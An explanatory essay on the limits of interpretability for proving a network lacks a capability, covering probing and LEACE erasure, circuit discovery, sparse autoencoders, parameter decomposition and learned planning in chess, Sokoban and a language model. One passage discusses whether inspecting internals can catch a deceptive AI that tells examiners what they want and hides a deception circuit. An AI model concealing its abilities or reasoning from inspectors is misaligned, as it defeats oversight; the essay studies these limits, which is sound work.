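He, Li and colleagues (2026) measured these limits in practice in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*. They used LEACE to erase attributes from the activations of four image networks on CelebA, a collection of labelled photographs of faces, and then tried to recover those attributes with probes. They report the probability that a probe ranks a random face with the attribute above a random face without it, so 0.5 is chance. Linear probes scored exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit the eraser, as the theorem requires. On new photographs they scored between 0.538 and 0.554, because the average activations for faces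 with and without the attribute are no longer exactly equal. Nonlinear probes scored between 0.863 and 0.903.

They then used LEACE on chest X-ray activations to erase information about whether a patient had a chest tube. Tubes are common among patients with a collapsed lung and rare among others. After the erasure, a linear probe within each diagnosis group still scored 0.606, and their strongest combination of linear and nonlinear probes scored 0.771. Splitting the patients by diagnosis has the same effect as keeping only the Othello positions with black to move. He and colleagues prove that if the diagnosis and the tube are statistically associated, no released version of the activations can hide the tube from linear probes both overall and within each diagnosis group unless it also hides the diagnosis from them.

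### Information that a reader can use

An inspector who measures mutual information is still choosing a reader, one with unlimited computing power. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing the activations reduces that reader's uncertainty about the label. On the four points it is one bit, since the point determines the class.

The mutual information between a network's activations and a label hardly depends on the network. By the data-processing inequality, the activations can't contain more information about the label than the input does. If the network maps different inputs to different activations, they contain exactly as much, so the mutual information is the same at every layer, whether the network is trained or has random weights. Encrypting the activations wouldn't change it either, although nobody without the key could read anything from them. *LEACE* raises this possibility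 as a worst case for anyone trying to erase a concept completely.

Usable information depends on a stated family V of readers, such as all linear probes. It is

I_V = H_V(Z) − H_V(Z | X),

where H_V(Z) is the lowest average log loss that a reader in V can achieve without seeing the activations X, and H_V(Z | X) is the lowest it can achieve with them. On the four points, linear readers have a loss of one bit either way, so their usable information is zero. Readers that can multiply have the full bit. Usable information can also grow from layer to layer, which mutual information cannot. If the next layer computes the product xy and stores it as a third activation, linear readers go from zero to one bit. Much of what a network does consists of making information easier for its own later layers to read.

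*LEACE* argues that if no probe in a class V can predict a concept better than a constant guess, the network can't use the concept either, provided V is expressive enough relative to the network. For a probe at the third of eight layers, V would have to include everything the remaining five layers can compute, which is far more than a linear probe can compute. If the claim is that the capability would stay absent under further training, V must also include everything those layers could learn to compute within the training budget.

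A low score can also come from the data. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained small transformers to combine the results of simulated scientific studies, which required them to infer how much the studies truly differed. A probe tried to predict the total weight that the studies deserve. In the largest network, the share of variance it explained fell from 0.64 to 0.40 when Garg switched to a different kind of data, and the network's own errors grew at least twelvefold. This looks like a representation breaking down. But because Garg had written the program that generated the data, it was possible to calculate a ceiling, the best score for any reader of the full input, and a floor, the best score for a reader that sees only the simplest part of it. The ceiling had fallen from 0.82 to 0.47, while the floor had risen from 0.01 to 0.09. With

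U = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor),

the probe recovered 78% of the available range before the change and 82% after it. The lower score came from less informative data.

When the floor and ceiling on a probe's score nearly coincide, a null result is uninformative, because even a network with the ability could not score much above the floor. Garg's paper is a single-author preprint, and outside simulations both limits have to be estimated. Garg also rechecked four well-known probing studies of language models, including the Othello work, against a floor computed from the input text. Some of their claims held up, but the text alone largely explained others.

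### Codes that are not directions

Linear probes suit networks that store each feature as a direction, but a network doesn't have to store features that way. A recurrent network, for example, reads its input one item at a time and carries a single list of numbers forward, and it could store a sequence in the size of a number. Suppose it keeps two digits in one activation by adding a tenth of the second digit to the first, so that 3 and 7 become 3.7. A linear probe can read the first digit well, but it can only test whether the second digit is at least 5 by applying a threshold to the activation. The correct answer switches between "no" and "yes" 19 times as the activation rises from 0 to 9.9, so the best threshold is right for 55 of the 100 possible pairs. The network could still recover the second digit by subtracting the first and multiplying by ten.

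Researchers have not settled how common nonlinear codes are in large models. Nanda and colleagues presented their Othello result as support for the view that networks represent features linearly, but called that view controversial. Barez and colleagues describe methods from 2026 that change a model's behaviour by moving its activations along curved surfaces. Wurgaft and colleagues developed these methods because some concepts seem to fit such surfaces better than straight lines. The survey nevertheless recommends starting with simple probes and treating a property with caution if only nonlinear probes find it. That advice is sensible for showing that a property is present. For showing absence, the LEACE theorem has no practical counterpart that covers nonlinear readers in general. *LEACE* conjectures that hiding a concept from all nonlinear readers without ruining the activations is computationally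 infeasible, unless one knows in detail how the data arose. Three years later, He and colleagues still advise anyone worried about nonlinear readers to consider controls outside the activations, such as restricting access.

### Information that is present but unused

A successful probe can mislead in the opposite way, because the network may never use what the probe reads. Amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021, tests for this by removing the information and watching what happens to the output. If w is the direction a linear probe has found, the researcher replaces the activations h with

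h − (h·w / |w|²) w,

which leaves nothing along w, and lets the network continue. If its performance drops, it was probably using the information.

The result depends heavily on how cleanly the removal works. Elazar and colleagues removed information in many rounds, each time training a new probe on what was left. When *LEACE* reran their experiment on parts of speech in BERT, 20 rounds of the old method removed 360 dimensions and still left some of the information readable. LEACE removed 17 dimensions. The damage to BERT's predictions peaked at layer 6 with the old method. With LEACE, it was small before layer 8 and peaked at layer 11. Earlier work had found that linear probes read parts of speech best in earlier layers, so the network may not depend on a property most in the layers where it is easiest to read.

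If removing the information doesn't change the network's output, that is another null result. Barez and colleagues point out that the network may hold a second copy of the information or reach the same output by another route. The removal may also have missed a nonlinear copy.

### What a null result would say about language ability

The developer of the drone network claims that the network has no general language ability. No one can label each input 0 or 1 for language ability, so a single probe can't be trained to detect it. The inspector would have to break this ability down into properties that do have labels, such as a word's part of speech, the subject of a verb or whether a sentence is in the past tense. Each probe then tests one property at one layer, for one family of readers, on one set of texts and with one way of encoding text as maps. Probes trained only on ordinary maps would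 not test language.

None of these properties is a reliable sign of the ability. Random copies of BERT contain readable information about parts of speech but have no command of language. A model can also keep some of its ability after such information is erased. *LEACE* describes an experiment that erased linearly readable information about parts of speech from the input to every layer of several language models. LLaMA 7B normally needs 0.69 bits to predict each byte of text. After the erasure it needed 1.73, while a table of how often each token occurs needs 2.90. The model had become much worse but kept about half of its advantage over the table. Larger LLaMA models gave similar results, although three of the four models in another family did worse than the table. Linear probes for parts of speech would find almost nothing at the input to any layer of the altered LLaMA 7B, even though it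 still predicts text far better than token frequencies alone allow.

Null results on many such properties would still be useful if the same probes had found those properties in networks of the same design trained on language as a test. But the probes could also find nothing if the drone network handled text through variables that nobody had thought to label, as the Othello network did with disc colours.

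## How much of a network can circuit analysis explain?

Probes can miss an ability because the inspector has to guess in advance which variables to look for. Circuit analysis starts from the network's computation instead. If the inspector could trace everything the drone network does to parts with known functions, and those parts could not together write code, that would be much stronger evidence of absence than a long list of failed probes. But researchers have so far explained only part of any network, and several recent papers measure how large that part is.

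### How researchers find and test a circuit

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) divides circuit discovery into three steps. In the first, researchers represent the network as a graph. In a transformer, the nodes are the attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and the small feed-forward networks in each layer. An edge runs from each node to every later node that can receive its output. The graph for the smallest version of GPT-2 has about 32,500 edges.

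Researchers then choose a task and collect prompts for it. A popular task is completing sentences such as "Anna and Tom went to the market, and Tom gave a basket to". The network succeeds if it assigns a higher probability to "Anna" than to "Tom". Finally, they look for a small set of edges that accounts for the network's success on these prompts.

A researcher might hypothesize that one attention head detects the repeated name and another copies the remaining one. Activation patching tests this by running the network on two prompts that differ in one respect, such as which name is repeated. The researcher copies one part's activations from the second run into the first and checks whether the answer changes. Ablation replaces a part's output with zero, its average, or its value on an unrelated prompt. Automated methods do the same at scale. Some remove connections between parts one at a time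 and keep those whose removal hurts performance, while others use gradient descent to learn an on/off switch for every connection.

Let F(M) be the performance of the whole network M on the prompts, and F(C) its performance when everything outside the circuit C is ablated. The circuit is *faithful* if F(C) is close to F(M), *minimal* if every part of it is needed, and *complete* if it includes every part that contributes to the behaviour. A demanding test of completeness is to remove the same parts K from both the circuit and the network, and check that F(C without K) stays close to F(M without K) for every choice of K.

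Suppose two attention heads can each supply the right name without the other. A circuit that contains only the first head is faithful and minimal. But if researchers remove that head from both the circuit and the full network, the circuit fails while the network still succeeds by using the second head, so the circuit is incomplete. A full test of completeness would repeat this comparison for every subset of the circuit's parts. A circuit with 30 parts has about a billion subsets, so researchers can only test a sample.

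These criteria all apply to one behaviour on a chosen set of prompts. That is enough to support the claim that a circuit performs the task, but to rule out a capability, the inspector needs a complete explanation of the whole network on all inputs. If some part of the drone network becomes active only on maps that encode text, ablating it changes nothing on ordinary maps, so a circuit without that part can pass every test above.

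Activation patching can also miss parts that are active and necessary. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes a task where a model must track whether a variable holds a set or a string. Because the two prompts in each pair use the same variable name, the part that copies the name has the same activations in both runs. Patching it therefore has no effect, although the model cannot do the task without it.

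### Backups and rival circuits

Networks often contain spare mechanisms. Chen and colleagues recount that in 2022 Wang and colleagues found heads in GPT-2 that do little in normal operation but restore much of the performance on the name task when a researcher ablates the main heads for it. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues described a similar "hydra effect", in which another part of the model makes up for an ablated head or layer. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats this as a case of overdetermination, where several mechanisms are each sufficient for the same behaviour.

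After finding one circuit for the name task, Chen and colleagues searched for another, with a penalty on reusing the first circuit's edges. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges, and each scored 100% with all edges outside it set to zero. They shared only 96 edges, compared with about 46 for two random selections of the same sizes. As the team found more circuits, up to 20, the set of edges common to all of them kept shrinking. The team also found a three-edge circuit, and could still find good circuits after excluding any one of its edges.

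They also ran a common check of completeness, which removes the circuit from the network and tests what is left. Without the first circuit, the network scored 46.2%, slightly worse than guessing between two names. But the remaining network still included 1,193 of the 1,289 edges in the second circuit, which scores 100% alone. Perhaps the 96 shared edges are vital to the second circuit, or perhaps other edges interfere with it. Either way, the check did not reveal that most of the second circuit remained, so the low score could be mistaken for proof that the first circuit contained everything relevant.

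The model may not really use all these circuits. Ramanujan and colleagues searched image networks with random weights and showed that choosing which connections to keep can create an ability. Choosing 1,158 edges out of 32,500 takes about 7,200 bits of information, which may be enough to build in part of a simple skill. This doubt applies less to the three-edge circuit, because choosing three edges takes only about 42 bits.

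In very small networks, researchers can check every subnetwork. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They checked all its subnetworks and found many that matched the full network on every input. Individual subnetworks could be validly interpreted as logic gates in several ways. The researchers also started from two different algorithms for XOR and found perfect matches for both inside the same network.

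An inspector doesn't always need a unique explanation. This network has only four possible inputs, so an inspector can check its output for each one without knowing which explanation is right. Having several explanations becomes a problem when a network has too many possible inputs to test, because explanations that agree on the tested inputs may disagree on the rest.

Larger models show the same ambiguity to varying degrees. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in pretrained language models. Alternative circuits were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. Two forms of ablation, setting neurons to zero and replacing their values with those from other inputs, gave completely conflicting results for the same neurons. According to *Certified Circuits* (2026), replacing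 the examples of a concept with equivalent ones can produce a substantially different circuit. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) similarly reports that different sentence templates for the name task lead to different families of circuits.

*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) cautions against reading too much into differences between the circuits that separate searches find, since circuits with different structures may carry out the same computation. That would reassure someone who wants to know how a network does a known task, but it helps much less with ruling out an unknown ability. If each search returns a different few per cent of the edges, the inspector has little reason to assume the remaining edges are idle.

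### What sparse autoencoders leave out

Heads and neurons often do several unrelated jobs, so many researchers first translate a network's activations into more legible features. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network trained to do this. It rewrites the activations h as

h = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ + ε,

where b is a constant vector, each d is a feature's direction, and each f is the strength of that feature on the current input. The dictionary may contain millions of features, but nearly all the strengths are zero on any one input. The last term, ε, is the error: whatever the dictionary fails to reproduce.

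To see how much the reconstruction error matters, researchers replace a network's activations with their reconstruction and measure how much worse the network predicts text. They can express the damage as the share of its training the original model had completed when it predicted equally badly. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) cites a result for GPT-4, in which researchers replaced the activations of a single layer with the output of an autoencoder with 16 million features. The altered model performed about as well as GPT-4 had after 10% of its training compute.

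That figure measures how much the error matters, not what it contains. Some of the error may be noise, and some may be features too rare to be included in the dictionary. Suppose an ability is active on one input in 10,000 and, when active, adds as much squared length to the activations as their total variance. Leaving it out raises the autoencoder's average error by 0.01% of the total variance, so an autoencoder that reproduces 99% of the variance could omit a hundred such abilities. Training for low average error therefore does little to make the autoencoder capture rarely active abilities, which are the ones an inspector worries about.

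An interpretable dictionary of features does not guarantee that the network has learned anything. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites work from 2025 in which autoencoders found apparently interpretable features in transformers with random weights.

Researchers can build circuits out of these features, but the circuits are large. Gao and colleagues describe earlier ones with thousands of nodes and hundreds of thousands of edges. Anthropic's attribution graphs, which Ameisen and colleagues introduced in 2025, are more manageable. They use cross-layer transcoders, which are related to sparse autoencoders and replace the computation of the feed-forward layers. Each transcoder feature reads the activations at one layer and can write to later layers. For a single prompt, the graph shows which features were active and how strongly each influenced the others and the output.

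The method works on commercial models and many kinds of behaviour. But Gao and colleagues point out that its graphs don't fully explain why attention heads attend where they do. The connections between features are also too noisy to interpret for the model in general, so researchers have to draw a new graph for each prompt. Studying a thousand graphs would therefore give an inspector only a partial account of how the network handles a thousand inputs.

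Bushnaq and colleagues add that an attribution graph records how strongly one part influenced another but not the function that connects them, so nobody can calculate the model's output from the graph alone. The transcoder that replaces the original layers can also perform computations they could not, so a simple graph may describe the transcoder better than the network.

### Training a network that people can read

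Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried to avoid the translation step by training transformers in which most weights are zero. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron has only a few connections to follow. They trained all the models on Python code, and most have eight layers and activations of 2,048 numbers.

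They tested the models on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that reached a fixed level of performance, with everything else frozen at its average activation. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predict code equally well. Ablating only the circuit severely damaged performance.

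The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and nine edges. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another records which type it is, and an attention head later copies the type to the end of the string. Another circuit determines whether to close one list or two. It averages a signal for open brackets over the preceding text and treats a high average as a sign of a nested list. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. Long lists did cause this error, both in that model and in ordinary models of similar ability. A correct prediction about untested inputs is much better evidence of understanding than a good score on the prompts used to find the circuit.

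Still, they explained three tasks in detail, and each circuit took about one researcher-day. A standard transformer of the shape they usually used has about 400 million weights in its layers, and keeping one in 1,000 leaves about 400,000. The circuit for quotation marks has nine edges, a tiny fraction of even those remaining weights.

The circuits also fall short of a stricter standard called causal scrubbing. Under this standard, performance must not suffer when a researcher replaces any supposedly irrelevant activation with its value on any other input, or swaps any two activations that have the same interpretation. Freezing irrelevant parts at their averages is an easier test to pass. Swapping activations with the same interpretation preserved performance on only some tasks.

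*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends the coverage from circuits to single weights. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models. This is a step towards explaining a network without starting from a list of tasks.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and expect that sparse models will probably never match the most capable ordinary ones. In preliminary experiments, they also trained sparse models alongside existing ordinary ones, with learned translations between the two, and could use the sparse model to change the ordinary model's answers in two tasks.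 For the drone network, the developer would have to train a new sparse planner, and any certificate would apply to that planner instead of the original file.

### Assigning every weight to a part

Parameter decomposition works on the weights of an existing network. It writes each weight matrix W as a sum of simple pieces plus a remainder:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ.

Each piece reads the activations along one direction, v, and writes along another, u. The pieces and the remainder add up to W exactly, so the method cannot leave out any weight. A second network learns to predict which pieces matter on each input, and training pushes it to select as few as possible.

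An early version stored each component as a full set of weights for the network, which takes far too much memory for a large model. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) introduced the simpler pieces and tested their importance by randomly turning down the supposedly unimportant ones. Bushnaq and colleagues added an adversary that searches for the combination of these supposedly unimportant pieces whose removal does the most damage.

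The test uses an adversary because removing all the unimportant pieces together is too lenient. If two pieces cancel each other, removing both leaves the output unchanged, even though removing only one would change it. A decomposition could also contain a separate piece for every training example, fitted to reproduce the model's output on that example. Such a lookup table would pass the lenient test perfectly without explaining how the network works. The adversarial test rules it out by requiring the output to stay the same when any combination of unimportant pieces is removed.

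Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They left out the matrix that converts between tokens and activations, which holds about 39 million of the parameters, and decomposed the other 28 million into 38,912 pieces. About 10,000 of the pieces matter on at least some inputs, and on average 205 matter at each position in a text. Storing the pieces takes at most about 150 million numbers, roughly five times as many as the weights they replace.

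The amount of the model that this analysis explains depends on which parts of the model are left active. The original model has a loss of 2.71 (lower is better). The figures below all exclude the remainder Δ.

| Pieces left switched on | Loss | Share of training compute at which the original did as well |
|---|---|---|
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Important pieces, with the rest turned down at random | 2.84 | 27% |
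| Only pieces marked as important | 2.94 to 3.02 | 8 to 12% |

The first row shows that the pieces together contain nearly everything. The last row matters more for an explanation because it tests whether the pieces marked as important are enough. The method does about as well on this measure for a whole model as the autoencoder did for a single layer of GPT-4, though the comparison is rough because the models are so different.

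The decomposition does worse when an adversary searches for the most damaging way to turn down the supposedly unimportant pieces. Bushnaq and colleagues used KL divergence, which is zero for identical predictions, to measure how far the model's predictions moved from the original. It reached 0.83 after 20 steps of search and 40 after 320 steps, so turning down the right pieces can change the output drastically. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think a good decomposition has to withstand every such attack, since an adversary can exploit meaningless interference between pieces, but they acknowledge that they cannot say how much resistance is enough.

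A study of bracket closing shows how a lenient test can produce a false claim of absence. After the text "< u , v", the model gives the closing bracket ">" a probability of 0.547. A lenient search found a circuit of only 14 pieces that made the right prediction, but the circuit failed completely once an adversary could act on the other pieces. In a larger circuit, switching off the attention outputs of one layer left the probability of the bracket at almost 1 under the lenient test, as if that layer contributed nothing. Switching off the same pieces in the full model lowered the probability to 0.015.

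The drone network has 20 million parameters, which is within the size range this method has reached. The inspector could in principle divide all its weights into pieces and examine each one, but would then have to work out what thousands of pieces do together. Bushnaq and colleagues have attempted this for only a few behaviours.

### How much understanding is enough?

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in a 2025 essay that interpretability is a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards for powerful AI. The usual reasoning is that a deceptive system can give examiners the answers they want, but disguising its internal processes would be much harder. Neel Nanda, who took part in the second study of the Othello network, replied that he used to believe this but no longer does. He accepts the criticism of behavioural tests but thinks tests of internals have equally basic flaws. He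 asks how anyone could know that they had not missed a circuit for deception, and whether they would need to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of the model. He still considers interpretability useful as one imperfect safeguard among several.

The exchange was about deception, but the question applies equally to a missing capability. Any such percentage depends on what is counted. If 999 of every 1,000 weights in a network are zero, identifying the zeros accounts for 99.9% of the weights but explains nothing about what the network does. Bushnaq and colleagues' pieces come within 0.4% of the original model's loss, but that gap is equivalent to 18% of the original model's training compute.

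The absolute size of the unexplained part also matters. In a model with a trillion parameters, 0.1% is a billion, enough for about 15 copies of the whole language model that Bushnaq and colleagues studied. In the drone network, 0.1% is 20,000. A small coding skill could easily fit in that space, since the sparse circuit for nested lists has only four edges. A general command of language almost certainly could not fit there by itself, but it might not have to. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* describes growing evidence that language models reuse the same parts for different tasks, so 20,000 unexplained weights could combine well-understood parts in ways the inspector has not considered.

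One commenter replied to Nanda that if researchers understand 99.9% of a model, they can run only that part, so nobody needs to search the rest for whatever might be hidden there. This is a good answer in principle because it replaces a claim about the original network with one about a smaller network that people will actually use. The inspector could require the developer to delete every unexplained piece of the drone network and fly the drones with what remains.

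At present, the deletion reduces performance too much. With only its important pieces running, the 67-million-parameter model performs about as well as it would with a tenth of its training, and those pieces are far from fully understood. Another participant in the discussion accepted the principle but doubted that any existing explanation accounts for more than roughly 20 to 50% of even the small part of a model it addresses. A route planner may lose less performance from deletion than a language model because its task is narrower, and the inspector could measure this directly.

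Nanda objects that the part of a network people claim to understand may contain more than they think. A feature's label may be slightly wrong, and the feature's exact strength may carry information the label omits. If researchers label a feature "inside a quotation" and then run the model with the feature's original strengths, they keep whatever else those strengths encode. If a network packs two digits into one activation, for example, such a reconstruction would preserve both digits even if the label mentioned only the first.

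Gao and colleagues tested something close to this by forcing each node in their circuits to take one of only two values, so that it could convey only whether its concept was present. The circuits still worked on many tasks, but not on others. In the circuit for nested lists, one node has three meaningful levels (outside a list, inside one, and inside a nested one), and some attention signals grow steadily through the text. These differences are harmless and have simple explanations. But they occur in models built to be easy to interpret, on tasks chosen for their simplicity, so Nanda's objection is more than theoretical.

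A stricter version of the commenter's proposal could meet Nanda's objection. The inspector would replace each feature with a value calculated from its label alone, in effect writing a readable program that does the network's job. If the program plans routes well enough, the developer can use it and discard the network. Nanda accepts that a stricter definition of understanding might answer his objection, but he mainly doubts that anyone can reach that level of understanding. He would also still worry about what emerges when many parts that make sense individually work together. With the drone planner, for example, an inspector could understand every step of a method for finding shortest routes and still not notice that it solves scheduling problems when someone draws them as maps.

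## What was found when researchers looked for planning inside networks?

The drone network plans routes, so an inspector should expect to find planning inside it. Determining how far that planning extends is harder. Researchers have found planning inside a chess network, a network that solves box-pushing puzzles, and a commercial language model. Their experiments show both what such a search can find and how easily it can miss something.

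### Looking ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine, normally combines a neural network with a search program that tries out sequences of moves. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) asked whether the network also looks ahead by itself. They removed the search program and studied the part that takes one board position and gives every legal move a probability. This network has 109 million parameters in 15 layers, with a separate list of activations for each of the 64 squares.

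A good player can handle many positions by rules of thumb, so Jenner and colleagues needed positions that demand look-ahead. They started with 900,000 puzzles from the chess site Lichess, each with one winning move and a known best line of play. They discarded the puzzles that a smaller, weaker version of Leela could solve and those that Leela itself got wrong, which left about 22,500. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. Sacrificing the knight makes sense only because of the rook move, which is the third move counting both players.

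For each puzzle, they made a slightly altered board, for example by adding or removing a piece. They picked alterations that greatly changed Leela's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network, so that the difference would mostly not matter to rules of thumb. Then they ran Leela on the original board, but replaced one square's activations at one layer with those from the altered board. They measured the effect in log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of the correct move. At layer 10, replacing the activations of the square where the third move lands (h4 in the example) lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to take a move from 50% to 13%. Doing the same to the most influential of the remaining squares in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the square where the first move lands, lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to take a move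 from 50% to 37%.

One attention head in the 12th layer often carries information from the third move's square to the first move's square. A single number controls how much passes between those two squares. Setting it to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles, a much larger effect than setting the head's other 4,095 numbers to zero together. Other heads attend between squares that are a knight, bishop or rook move apart, and seem to help work out what a piece could do after the third move. Blocking that information in the heads for the relevant piece lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles tested. A probe predicted the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on a network with random weights.

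Together, these results are strong evidence that Leela looks ahead in some positions. They don't explain how it does so, and Jenner and colleagues did not test whether it compares different lines of play. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) examined 609 puzzles with two almost equally good first moves. Disturbing the square of the third move in one line often made the network more likely to choose the other line, so it probably compares alternative lines. Cruz also found traces of the fifth and seventh moves, although the seventh was barely readable.

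Some of Cruz's negative results are just as useful to an inspector. The head in the 12th layer matters most in puzzles where the opponent immediately captures the piece that has just moved. In puzzles where all three moves land on different squares, patching any single head had little effect. A researcher who started with those puzzles might have concluded that Leela has no heads for look-ahead. When the opponent's moves land on squares that no other move lands on, patching gave no clear sign that those moves matter, yet probes could read them from the activations. Cruz acknowledges that the methods may miss effects spread over many components, and that the results cannot settle whether Leela plans or matches sophisticated patterns.

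### Puzzles that Leela solves and then gets wrong

Jenner and colleagues left out the puzzles that Leela failed because they saw no reason to expect the best line of play inside a network that had not found it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) studied those puzzles in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*. They used the logit lens, which switches off the contributions of all layers after a chosen one and reads off the move the network would then make. They found many "forgotten puzzles", in which the winning move was the top choice at a middle layer but the network's final output was a different move.

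They collected 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 solved ones using the same selection criteria as the earlier study, with a further condition for the forgotten puzzles. The network had to be able to finish the combination it did not start, which meant giving more than 50% probability to each of its own remaining moves in the winning line once someone had played the correct first move.

Sandmann and colleagues then repeated the look-ahead experiments on the forgotten puzzles. Patching gave the same pattern, with somewhat smaller effects. Zeroing the single number in the 12th-layer head again lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of cases. Probes read the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. Part of that gap may come from the positions themselves, since probes on a random network also did worse on the forgotten puzzles. The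 look-ahead also seems to have produced at least some of the correct moves in the middle layers. In forgotten puzzles where patching had detected look-ahead and the correct move still ranked first at the second-to-last layer, zeroing that number removed the move from first place 29.9% of the time.

A preference for safe play appears to override the correct move. The winning line involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, and in 68.3% the network plays a quiet move instead. Layer by layer, the network's choices shift from attacking towards protecting its own king and reducing the opponent's threats. In 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the network keeps the solution until its last feed-forward computation.

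To test this explanation, Sandmann and colleagues used ordinary games to estimate the direction in the activations that makes the network give more weight to the opponent's threats. They pushed the activations at layer 13 the opposite way. With this one change, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the change fixed 519 failures and caused 129 new ones.

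Puzzles often reward sacrifices, so a push towards aggressive play could raise the recovery rate without look-ahead. With the same push, the network also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that it had not solved at any layer. The evidence that look-ahead was operating in the forgotten puzzles therefore comes mainly from the patching and ablation results. Those causal tests covered only one network, although Sandmann and colleagues found forgotten puzzles in several versions of Leela.

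Even so, the forgotten puzzles clearly show that a network can fail at a task without lacking the mechanism for it. An evaluator who looked only at the moves would have recorded 8,648 failures on problems that require look-ahead, and would have been wrong to conclude that the look-ahead mechanism was missing. Nobody had trained Leela to hide anything. The failures don't come from a badly chosen training goal either, because Leela's usual training procedure, applied to these positions, would have put 93.1% of the weight on the correct move.

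These results don't show that every failure conceals an ability, because Sandmann and colleagues chose puzzles where the right move appeared at some layer. In the general set, the network failed about 1,140 puzzles. The recovery rates imply that the right move appeared at some layer but was lost in roughly 450 of them, and never appeared at any layer in the other 690. But steering led the network to solve about a third of those 690, so reading the preferred move at every layer is not a reliable test of absence either.

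### Plans that researchers can read in Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto target squares on a grid but cannot pull them, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. In 2019, Guez and colleagues introduced a type of recurrent network that learned the game by trial and error. They gave it no planning program and no model of how moves change the board, but it behaved as though it planned. For example, it solved more levels when it had extra time to process the starting position. Later studies used probes to read the network's future moves from its activations.

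Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that probes were unnecessary because the network stores its plans in a form that people can read directly. The network has three layers of 32 channels, and each channel is a grid with one number for each square of the board. The researchers inspected all 96 channels by hand.

| What the channel represents | Channels |
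|---|---|
| Future path of a box | 20 |
| Future path of the player | 10 |
| Paths in two or more directions combined | 29 |
| The player's next move | 8 |
| Positions of targets, boxes or the player | 8 |
| No pattern found | 21 |

The 59 channels that represent paths are called "path channels". A high number at a square in a "box right" channel means that if a box reaches that square, the player will push it right.

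The network starts a plan by marking short pieces of path next to the boxes and the targets. Small sets of weights called kernels then extend each piece one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, with a bias towards straight paths. Where a path runs into an obstacle, the network writes negative values. The same kernels carry these values back along the path and erase its last few steps, so that another route can form. If two routes give a box different directions on the same square, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

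Taufeeque and colleagues confirmed that the network uses these plans. Editing the channels for box and player paths changed the player's move in 88.1% of cases. They also ablated channels by erasing what each had carried over from the previous step, while letting the network recompute it from the current board. Ablating the 59 path channels cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Ablating 37 path channels chosen at random still cut it by 41.3%, so the number of channels doesn't fully explain the difference.

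This is one of the most complete accounts of planning in any trained network, and Taufeeque and colleagues found the same main mechanisms in four other separately trained networks. Yet they describe the network as only partially reverse-engineered. It plays a single game, and they could not label 21 of its 96 channels (22%). All 21 belong to the group of 37 channels whose ablation reduced performance by 10.5%, so some may well contribute to solving levels. The experiment doesn't separate their effect from that of the 16 labelled channels in the group.

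The researchers also used their understanding of the kernels to help the network plan longer paths. The network had trained only on 10 × 10 boards. When they multiplied the kernels that extend paths by 1.4, it could maintain longer paths and solved a 40 × 40 level. An inspector who had tested the original network on large boards might have reported that it could not plan that far, although it needed only a simple rescaling of its weights.

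### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, sometimes chooses a rhyme before writing the line that ends with it. Because a language model writes one token at a time, it could instead improvise each line and look for a rhyme only at the end. Given a line about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it", the model wrote a second line that ended in "rabbit". The researchers' attribution graphs showed that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

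The researchers suppressed these features and injected one for "green", which changed the word at the end of the line. This worked only when they intervened at the line break. Suppressing "rabbit" also changed earlier words, so the line led up to "habit" instead. In a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time.

Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. They leave open whether the model doesn't always plan or their auxiliary network lacks features for some planned words. Their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of all the prompts they tried. They present their findings as existence proofs that certain mechanisms operate in certain contexts, so failing to find planned-word features for a poem is not evidence that the model improvised it.

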